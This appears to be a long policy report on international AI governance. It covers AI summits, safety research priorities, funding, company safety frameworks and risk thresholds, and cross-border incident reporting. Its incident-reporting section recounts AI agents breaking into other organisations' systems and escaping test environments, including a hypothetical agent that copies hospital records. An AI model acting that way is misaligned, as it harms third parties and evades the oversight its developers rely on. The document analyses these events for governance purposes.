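The hosts of the Paris summit largely ignored the report's first full edition. The physicist Max Tegmark said the summit should at least have addressed the report's security concerns, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

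The declaration that India's government negotiated for the New Delhi summit left out frontier AI altogether, and ignorance of the evidence can't explain the omission. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who announced the declaration, also wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. In it, he called model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments practical ways to prevent serious failures. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises certain precautions if a model reaches a given level of ability.

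No AI summit has taken place since the UN panel's brief, but delegates heard the panel's preliminary report at the UN Dialogue in July. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American speaker there emphasised adoption and economic growth, while the EU speaker called for an independent scientific baseline, both familiar positions.

The September brief came out on the day the leaders of Finland and Norway called for control of frontier models. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed both the brief and the call, WAM (2026) reported. He also urged states to consider an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when models cross a capability threshold. But the two leaders had presumably prepared their initiative before the brief appeared, and OpenAI's chief executive was already due to address the Security Council that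 week. The incident probably did more than the brief to put loss of control on the agenda.

Agreement between the two assessments is also weaker confirmation than it seems, since Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The UN panel's consensus rule limits this problem, because the other 39 members would have to accept his view of the evidence.

### Research priorities in Singapore

Bengio is also on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, a list of the problems that AI safety researchers should work on next. Singapore organised a conference to draw it up in April 2025 and another to revise it in May 2026. Participants commented on drafts over several rounds, and the writers kept the points with broad support.

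The contributors to the second edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office were represented too, as were India's IT ministry and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body. No US government body appears on the list. The document covers four areas:

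- **Risk assessment:** measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, for example with tests that still work when a model recognises that it is in one.
- **Development:** building systems that do what their designers specified, and removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that users can't easily train it back in.
- **Control:** monitoring systems in use and stopping them when necessary, including checks on AI that supervises other AI.
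- **Societal resilience:** preparing for failures and misuse, for example by repairing software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Bengio and colleagues first gave the fourth area its own part in the 2026 edition, because misuse and malfunctions had increased so much that prevention alone was not enough. They were especially concerned about open-weight models, which they estimated to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A developer can't withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it. They also wrote a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure a person can interrupt it.

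Competitors could share some of this work with little harm to themselves. Bengio and colleagues compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. The work they think could be shared includes definitions of unacceptable risk, some evaluations, standards for managing risk, and certain methods of verification. One such method would use features built into computer chips to prove that a company or state is keeping a promise, without revealing its secrets. They exclude areas that involve sensitive intellectual property.

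The list is less useful for deciding what to fund first. A summary for officials sorts the research into seven policy areas, from child safety to biological weapons, and names several priorities in each. It doesn't rank the areas, estimate costs or assign the work, so a funder could cite it to justify almost any safety project. This breadth probably also made agreement easier.

Bengio and colleagues also admit that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but developers lacked strong enough incentives to use them. For example, they consider the science on child abuse images comparatively mature and blame slow adoption of common standards. Governments could fund every priority on the list and still see little improvement if companies don't use the results.

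### Who pays for safety research?

Joint funding for safety research is much smaller than funding for AI in general. The money announced at the Network's launch was the sum of separate commitments from governments and foundations, and it was not for research on severe risk.

The UK institute's Alignment Project is closer to a common fund. It pays for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from partners that included the Canadian institute, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders. Amazon Web Services offered computing power. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the UK institute had chosen about 60 projects in eight countries.

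In the New Delhi summit declaration, governments took note of the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. Sharing existing tools costs little, and countries without an AI safety institute may benefit most. But the declaration set no budget for the collection, which needs maintenance because a test that is hard for today's models may be too easy in a year.

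| Initiative | Amount announced | Source of the money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network research on AI-generated content (2024) | Over $11 million | Governments and foundations, separately | Safety |
| Alignment Project (2025) | £15 million, later £27 million | UK and Canadian bodies, companies, philanthropies | Safety |
| Current AI (2025) | $400 million | France, other governments, companies, philanthropies | General |
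| Trusted AI Commons (2026) | None | – | Safety |
| Expansion of Canada's AI Safety Institute (2026) | C$50 million | Canada | Safety |
| Canada's fund for access to computing power (2026) | C$700 million | Canada | General |

The largest joint fund in the table is Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists the French government, Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation among the funders. The foundation planned to widen access to good datasets and invest in open-source tools. Fortune (2025) reported that it hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its initial $400 million is about eleven times the size of the Alignment Project.

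Open tools can help safety researchers, but Current AI's purpose is to make AI serve the public interest, not to find out whether a frontier model can escape human control. In April 2026 the French and Japanese governments welcomed a memorandum of understanding between the foundation and the Japanese company Sakana AI, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI分野の協力に関する日仏共同声明（概要）* (2026). A memorandum records an intention to work together, and doesn't show that either organisation has spent or built anything.

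### Canada's plan for middle powers

Canada proposed a more ambitious kind of sharing in its national AI strategy of June 2026. "A coalition of aligned democracies" would combine research, talent, computing power and government purchasing to offer an alternative to the dominant companies, according to AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). The coalition is aimed at "middle powers", countries with some money and expertise but no AI company that can match the leading American and Chinese ones.

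Canada's main concern was dependence on foreign suppliers. The following week, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access for all customers to comply. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, quotes a Brussels think-tank researcher who said that Europe and Canada could be left "in an extremely vulnerable position". The episode made the case for a shared alternative much stronger, but only as a way to secure access. Middle powers could build a model that gave them access but still had the same safety problems as the American ones.

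Most of the spending Canada announced is national and has little to do with safety. *Canada launches 'AI for All Strategy' to boost sovereignty, create jobs* (Aydogan, 2026) lists C$700 million for access to computing power, C$500 million for regional projects, C$500 million for stakes in AI companies and nearly C$350 million for research institutes. Together these come to about C$2 billion. Blakes, a law firm, puts the money for expanding Canada's AI Safety Institute at C$50 million, about a fortieth of that. The share for safety may be a little higher, because the research institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton can also study safety.

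The Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, complained that the UK had launched its own institute with £100 million, more than three times Canada's funding. Per person, the UK's funding was still about twice Canada's.

Canada has started to work with other countries on AI, though so far mainly on trade and investment. It has formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany and counts 12 international partnerships on AI. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the alliance as a way to attract foreign investment, showcase Canadian talent and open markets for Canadian firms. The alliance could lead to joint research, but it doesn't yet have a shared laboratory or budget.

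Seven months earlier, Bengio and co-authors from institutes in Canada, the UK, France, Germany and Sweden had made a similar proposal in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, urging mid-sized economies to pool infrastructure, data and talent. They argued that countries without their own cutting-edge models or the hardware to train them would have to choose between dependence and weakness, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025).

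A public project could give safety higher priority than a company under pressure from investors would. It could also make matters worse by adding another competitor to the race to build more capable models. Governments that had spent heavily to catch up would find it hard to delay a release, even if their own safety researchers asked them to.

### Would AI safety benefit from its own CERN?

People who want a shared facility for AI often point to CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva. Twelve countries founded it in 1954. Its members pay according to their national income and share its particle accelerators. Under its founding convention, it does no military work and makes its results public. At the Paris summit, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, compared CERN with her plan for large AI computing centres, though these were for general development.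 A former head of CERN is leading preparations for the Geneva summit, so the comparison may come up again there.

Governments now depend heavily on companies for knowledge of frontier models, and the UN panel found that existing safety tools often rely on the limited testing data that companies disclose. A public laboratory for AI safety could employ specialists who don't work for a developer, and give researchers from smaller countries computing power they couldn't afford at home. It would also have permanent staff, which the summits lack. During the Cold War, CERN gave scientists from rival blocs a place to work together.

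European countries built CERN together because physicists needed an enormous accelerator that no country wanted to pay for alone and that couldn't be divided among universities. This reasoning applies only partly to AI safety, because the computing power that safety researchers need can be spread over many sites. They also need access to the strongest models, which belong to companies. Without that access, a shared laboratory would have no very advanced models to study, even with excellent computers.

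The laboratory could use open-weight models instead. If these are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, as the Singapore participants estimated, they would still allow a great deal of useful research. But the laboratory might miss a danger that first appears in the newest closed models. It could train its own frontier model to avoid this, but that would be very expensive and would make it a general AI developer. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to Bengio and colleagues in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, whereas CERN's yearly budget is between one and two billion Swiss francs.

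Open publication is also difficult. CERN can publish its measurements of a new particle because nobody can sell the particle or use it in an attack. A safety laboratory could publish its methods for checking AI judges, but probably not its test questions about biological weapons or a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards. Members who saw each other as rivals might also want to restrict the results most relevant to severe risk.

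A single site would let researchers work together every day and make sensitive material easier to guard, but it would take time to agree on and build. CERN's members approved its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, and it started up in 2008. A computing centre takes much less time to build than a 27-kilometre tunnel, but negotiations over the host country, contributions and staff could still take years. A common fund can start sooner. The Alignment Project, for example, chose its first projects within seven months.

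A shared building may be more useful as a secure testing site than as a general research laboratory. The Singapore participants list secure infrastructure for outside evaluators among the needs that recur in every policy area. At such a site, researchers from several countries could examine a company's unreleased model without being able to copy it, and publish their conclusions while keeping the dangerous details private. Governments would have to persuade developers to bring their models there, or require it by law.

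## What risk limits did states and companies agree to set?

At the Seoul summit, AI companies promised to define when a risk from their models would be intolerable, and governments planned to work out common risk thresholds. Twelve of the 20 companies that eventually signed have published a safety framework, but most of the limits in them are vague. Governments have not agreed on any common threshold. The EU and some US states have instead made the companies' own frameworks a legal requirement.

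Companies agreed that their risk thresholds should match any relevant international agreements their home governments had joined. Without such an agreement, each company has had to choose its own thresholds.

### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Four more joined by February 2025. Each company had until the Paris summit to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks, so the first signatories had almost nine months. The UK government published the text, which has eight numbered clauses.

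| Clause | What companies promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Assessment before and during training only "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain them with examples | Each company chooses its own, with government input "as appropriate" |
| III | To explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | No minimum standard for safeguards |
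| IV | To set out what they will do at a threshold, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy the model | The company judges how much risk remains |
| V | To keep improving their tests, thresholds and safeguards | No measure of improvement |
| VI | To assign responsibility and resources | No outside supervision |
| VII | To tell the public how they carry out the promises | They may withhold dangerous details and some commercial secrets |
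| VIII | To explain how outsiders help to check their work | Only "how, if at all" |

Clause IV contains the strongest promise, since a company has to give up a model if it can't bring a risk below its threshold. But the company itself sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

Two other passages weaken the text further. The signatories defined frontier AI as models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones, so a company whose best model is a few months behind could argue that the promises don't yet apply to it. They also wrote that their approaches to all eight clauses "may evolve", as long as they explain the changes publicly.

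### From a test to a decision

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a well-made threshold pairs a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of knowledge about pathogens, with a measurable standard for the safeguards. If the model shows that sign, the safeguards must meet the standard, and if they can't, the company should pause.

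Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025, for example, one threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 partly through trials in which people planned a biological attack with and without the model's help. After the tests, the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The results didn't prove that it had, but Anthropic treated the doubt as enough to trigger the safeguards tied to the threshold.

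The policy then called for stricter safeguards. Anthropic added filters that scan conversations for help with such weapons and block it, and tightened security to make the model harder for thieves to copy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say, and the company released the model with the new protections. If the safeguards had not been ready, the policy would have required Anthropic to take temporary measures to reduce the risk or, if those failed, to withdraw the model.

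A company can also rewrite such a policy whenever it likes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pause commitments.

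Companies have a serious argument for such conditions, because a careful developer that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. But if every developer's restraint depends on the others', none has to stop first. The reviewers who graded companies for the index thought these conditions encouraged a race to the bottom. The conditions also fit badly with clause IV, which makes no exception for competition. A company could reply, though, that the clause allowing approaches to evolve covers the change.

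### Who published a framework

In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, only four companies had published safety frameworks, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Many others published theirs around the February 2025 deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) cites a tracker by civil-society researchers who, just after the deadline, compared the original 16 signatories' policies with the commitments. They judged that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

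*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no framework by November 2025. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Including IBM and Samsung could therefore raise the count from 12 frameworks to 14.

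The latest count, from July 2026, covers fewer companies. The Future of Life Institute examined nine leading developers, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven of them had signed the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Z.ai and Mistral still had not, sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed.

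Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral releases its models' weights, so customers can decide which safety controls they need. That may justify different safeguards, but Mistral could have explained them in the framework it promised.

### What the frameworks contain

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores a lot without new science.

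The frameworks were especially weak on limits. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition, and wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Few had committed to looking for dangers outside familiar categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

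Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and their benchmark builds on SaferAI's own earlier work. A different benchmark could produce higher scores, but undefined limits would still be just as hard to check.

The seven reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* reached a similar view by a looser method, grading the evidence on their own judgement without fixed weights. They gave no company more than a B− for its framework. Axios notes that the institute behind the index campaigns on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share this concern. That concern may have lowered the grades, but it doesn't affect the count of what each company published.

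### Publishing a framework and following it

None of these counts shows whether a company follows its framework. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's rating rests on the company's own survey answers, and the institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims.

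There are some signs that companies' practices don't match their policies. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of the model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Reviewers also found that xAI had thresholds but no procedure linking a breach to the decision to release a model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight earlier commitments, made to the US government in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, which companies promised again at Seoul, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its models well without disclosing it. But outsiders can't tell whether it does, which is a weakness in any promise that relies on public trust.

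### The governments' half of the bargain

The UK government presented the ministers' promise as stronger than it was. In its press release from Seoul, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, it said that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers of 27 countries and the representative of the EU wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. In the text that the Australian government published, they didn't say who would write the proposals, or that every country would use the same thresholds.

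They did outline what a threshold might take into account: a model's abilities and tendencies, its safeguards, how people could misuse it, where it is in use and how many people it reaches. But the Paris hosts left thresholds out of their statement, and no group of governments has agreed on any since. Six countries returned to frontier risks in the Paris Call of November 2026, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories accepted that no state or company can manage all the risks alone, but they set no common limits.

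Some governments have set a different kind of threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments do this because they can estimate computation in advance and it has roughly tracked ability. Regulators would rather act on dangerous abilities, but they often learn of these only after a company has trained or even released the model.

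Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as potentially posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ for its reporting rules, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold but a fifth of the American one.

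The Seoul ministers wanted thresholds for identifying models too dangerous to release. A computing threshold only identifies models for a regulator to examine, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation.

### Why a common limit is hard to agree

Uncertain test results are one obstacle, because a company whose model scores just over the limit will dispute the test. Governments could set the limit well below the level they fear, but then they would restrict some harmless models.

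Even a perfect test would measure only ability, and the risk also depends on how people use that ability. In an invented example, 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of attacks is

20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years.

If 20 groups are trying, an AI model that doubles each group's chances of success raises the expected rate from one attack every 50 years to one every 25. If 200 groups are trying, the same model raises the rate from one attack every five years to one every two and a half. Nobody knows how many groups are trying or how likely each is to succeed, so governments could agree completely on what a model can do and still disagree widely about the danger.

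Governments also tolerate different amounts of risk. A country with a large AI industry gets more of the profits and tax revenue from a new model, while an attack could happen anywhere. A country without such an industry might prefer a lower limit, partly because it has less to lose from one. Each government also has its own view of how much risk is acceptable in return for faster medical research or stronger defences against hackers.

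The greatest political difficulty may be that a threshold creates a duty to act. If a model from a leading domestic company crosses an agreed threshold, the government must either stop the release and anger the company, or allow it and admit that the limit means little. Without an agreed threshold, a government can decide each case as it likes. The United States did so in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its release. Other governments were left with no rule for predicting the next such decision.

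A common threshold would also leave most of the enforcement to the United States and China, because most frontier developers are American and most of the others are Chinese. China did not join the Seoul plan for thresholds, and the current US administration opposes global governance of AI.

### What companies promised at New Delhi

The companies' next set of summit promises had little to do with risk limits. On the Thursday of the New Delhi summit, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which leading foreign developers and several Indian companies had adopted. In the first commitment, the companies promised to publish statistics, drawn from anonymised data, on how people use their AI systems. Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) reports that companies are expected to publish them before the next summit, which gives them until June 2027.

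The second was to test how well their systems work in more languages and cultures, and to work with governments and researchers on the data needed for this. The companies kept more discretion here, since they wrote that they "aspire to improve" performance across languages, and each can choose which languages, tests and systems to prioritize.

Neither commitment concerned severe risk. Testing in more languages could help with safety, as the Network's joint exercises showed, but the companies promised to test quality and cultural fit, not safeguards. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people in the summit's corridors had discussed national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell took the existence of any commitments as a good sign and hoped they would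 lead to binding international agreements.

### Did voluntary promises lead to law?

Supporters of voluntary promises can cite the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Velasco and colleagues argued in 2025 that the code, among other initiatives, built on the summit commitments. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Companies still propose their own limits, but they have to justify them to a regulator.

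Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. By signing, Mistral accepted a duty to write a framework for regulators, although it has not published the one it promised at Seoul. This suggests that a legal duty can bind companies that ignore a voluntary one.

California has gone further by passing SB 53, a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also reward vagueness, since a company that writes only that it "may consider" a pause is unlikely to violate that commitment.

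The idea of a safety framework in these laws came from the companies, and it would have been harder to require one if none had existed. The Seoul commitments also helped to fill in the details of the EU's AI Act, but they did not prompt the decision to regulate. EU governments gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies signed the commitments, after three years of negotiation.

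The United Kingdom is better evidence for the view that voluntary promises delay law. A month before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK institute test models before release had not yet done so. When reporters asked the UK's technology department at the time of the summit when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The government elected that summer promised to legislate on the most powerful models, but had not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reviewed its record.

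This shows only that the promises gave ministers a convenient answer. The UK also wanted to attract AI companies and had preferred light regulation for years, so it might have delayed regulation even without the promises. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Whether governments added such measures depended mostly on what they already wanted.

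Companies are still making voluntary promises. According to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others signed ten principles for responsible development in December 2026. The principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland, LaCasse reports. In the United States, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

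Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball expects the US to stay with self-regulation for now.

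The accord covers who checks a company's controls and doesn't set a limit on risk. It could still help with the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, because an auditor with access to internal records could find out whether a company follows its framework. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

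## How would governments warn each other of AI incidents?

Governments do not yet have a common system for warning each other when an AI system causes harm or nearly does. The OECD has written a standard form for describing such incidents, and the EU requires some developers to report serious ones to its regulators. Otherwise, companies mostly decide what to disclose. After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026, prominent scientists and company heads asked for an international reporting system.

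Incident reporting is easier for governments to accept than risk thresholds, because they have to pass on specified facts by a deadline but don't have to limit what their companies build. Each new member also makes the scheme more useful to the others, because an AI agent can attack a computer in any country. Twenty countries would need 190 separate agreements to connect every pair (20 × 19 / 2), but only 20 links to a shared centre.

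The idea predates the 2026 incidents. At the Seoul summit, governments listed incident monitoring as something their AI safety institutes might do together. The Future Society (2026) reports that more than 140 people from government, industry, civil society and universities met in London in December 2025 to discuss joint action on AI, after preparations that included an expert workshop on AI incidents.

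### A break-in across a border

A hypothetical case shows what a reporting scheme has to do. A company in Country A tests an unreleased AI agent over a weekend by giving it hacking puzzles. The agent escapes its test environment, breaks into the network of a hospital group in Country B and copies some patient records while looking for answers to the puzzles. On Monday, hospital staff notice strange logins but can't tell who is behind them. On Wednesday, an engineer at the company finds the hospital's network address in the agent's logs.

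Somebody first has to decide whether this counts as an AI incident. The OECD settled its terms in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), and Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, built the reporting form on them. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

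- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a "hazard". The hospital case is probably an incident, because copying the records breached the patients' privacy. If the agent had got in but copied nothing, the company could have called the event a hazard. A scheme that covered only incidents would then have missed it, even though the same failure had let the agent out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) avoids this problem by counting events that "did or could have caused harm".

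The definition of an incident has already affected what companies disclose. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki, and the company knew but chose not to disclose it. It later said the episode was not a security incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

The hospital and the company must then judge how severe the event is. The OECD form offers five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The hospital lost a few records and stayed open, so its managers might choose "incident". Other governments would worry more that an agent had escaped and attacked a stranger's network without being told to. A scheme that based warnings on damage alone would not alert them until an agent caused more harm.

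If the event is serious enough, the company should report it to a named office in Country A, which calls its counterpart in Country B, which calls the hospital. Any of these steps can fail. The company's lawyers may want a full investigation first, officials in Country A may doubt that they can share a company's information abroad, and Country B may have no such office. The hospital could report the break-in to its own government, but it knows only that somebody broke in, so Country B wouldn't know whom to call.

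Companies and a government leader have disclosed several AI incidents, some of them months after they happened. In July, Hugging Face detected and disclosed a break-in to its systems, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause the following week, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about it in September, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot disclosed similar incidents months after they happened.

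These delays matter because agents work quickly. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, or roughly one every 25 seconds. A report that arrives after two weeks can help others fix the same weakness, but it is too late to stop the attack. Cybersecurity rules deal with this by splitting the report into stages. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, operators of essential services send an early warning, which can be short and incomplete, within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

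The two countries also need to agree on what stays confidential. Country B needs to know immediately which software flaw the agent used, but if the company published the flaw that day, criminals could attack every other hospital that uses the same software. A public account of what happened and what the company changed can come later. Cybersecurity teams label messages with a "traffic light" code that tells recipients how widely they may share them. Red restricts a message to the people addressed, and clear allows anyone to see it. The code depends on trust, and Country A may hesitate to send details of a flaw to a government whose own hackers could use it.

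Finally, somebody has to act on the warning. The company must stop the agent and preserve its logs, Country B's cybersecurity agency must help the hospital fix the security flaw, and an AI safety institute could check whether other developers' test environments have the same weakness. If nobody has assigned these jobs in advance, each body may assume another is doing them. Country B might also mistake the break-in for an attack by Country A's government and retaliate, which is a good reason for the governments to have a direct channel even if they share little else.

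### What exists so far

| | OECD framework | Hiroshima reports | EU duty for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One incident or hazard | A company's safety practices | One serious incident |
| Who reports | Anyone | Companies, voluntarily | Developers, by law |
| Deadline | None | None tied to an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Main reader | Governments and the public | The public | EU and national regulators |

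Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible questions from four sources, including a database of product recalls, and kept 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and its developer are optional, so a victim can file a report without knowing whose AI was responsible. But a report on the hospital case could answer every mandatory question and still leave out both countries and the company, which another government would need to know first.

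The form is meant to make incident reports comparable. Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test it and planned to let the public submit reports to the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, but they gave no guidance on what to do after an incident. When they wrote, the monitor drew its incidents from the news media. It could help researchers look for patterns, but a government that relied on it for warnings would learn of an incident only after journalists did.

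Under the G7's Hiroshima process, companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations had answered it by mid-2025. The published reports are easy to confuse with incident reports, but they describe a company's general practices. For example, one question is whether the company uses incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks. OpenAI answered "yes", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A government can't learn about any particular incident from that answer.

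The EU has the strongest reporting duty of the three. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the Code of Practice, an initial report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A separate duty covers makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) expected the EU's reporting mandate to take effect in August 2026.

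Companies file these reports with regulators, so outsiders can't easily judge how well companies comply. The duty is also poorly suited to accidents during testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its obligations under EU and Californian law, applies the company's risk assessment to models it has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased one. A report to the AI Office also doesn't automatically reach governments outside the EU.

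OpenAI partly filled the gap with a voluntary scheme in September 2026. Its staff can flag cases in which a model acts against its goals, instructions or safety limits. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but it set no deadline for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* reports that the Hugging Face break-in would have been a complex case. The cases without a deadline are therefore the ones another government would most want to hear about quickly. However, OpenAI could privately warn a victim long before it publishes anything.

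### Three proposals from 2026

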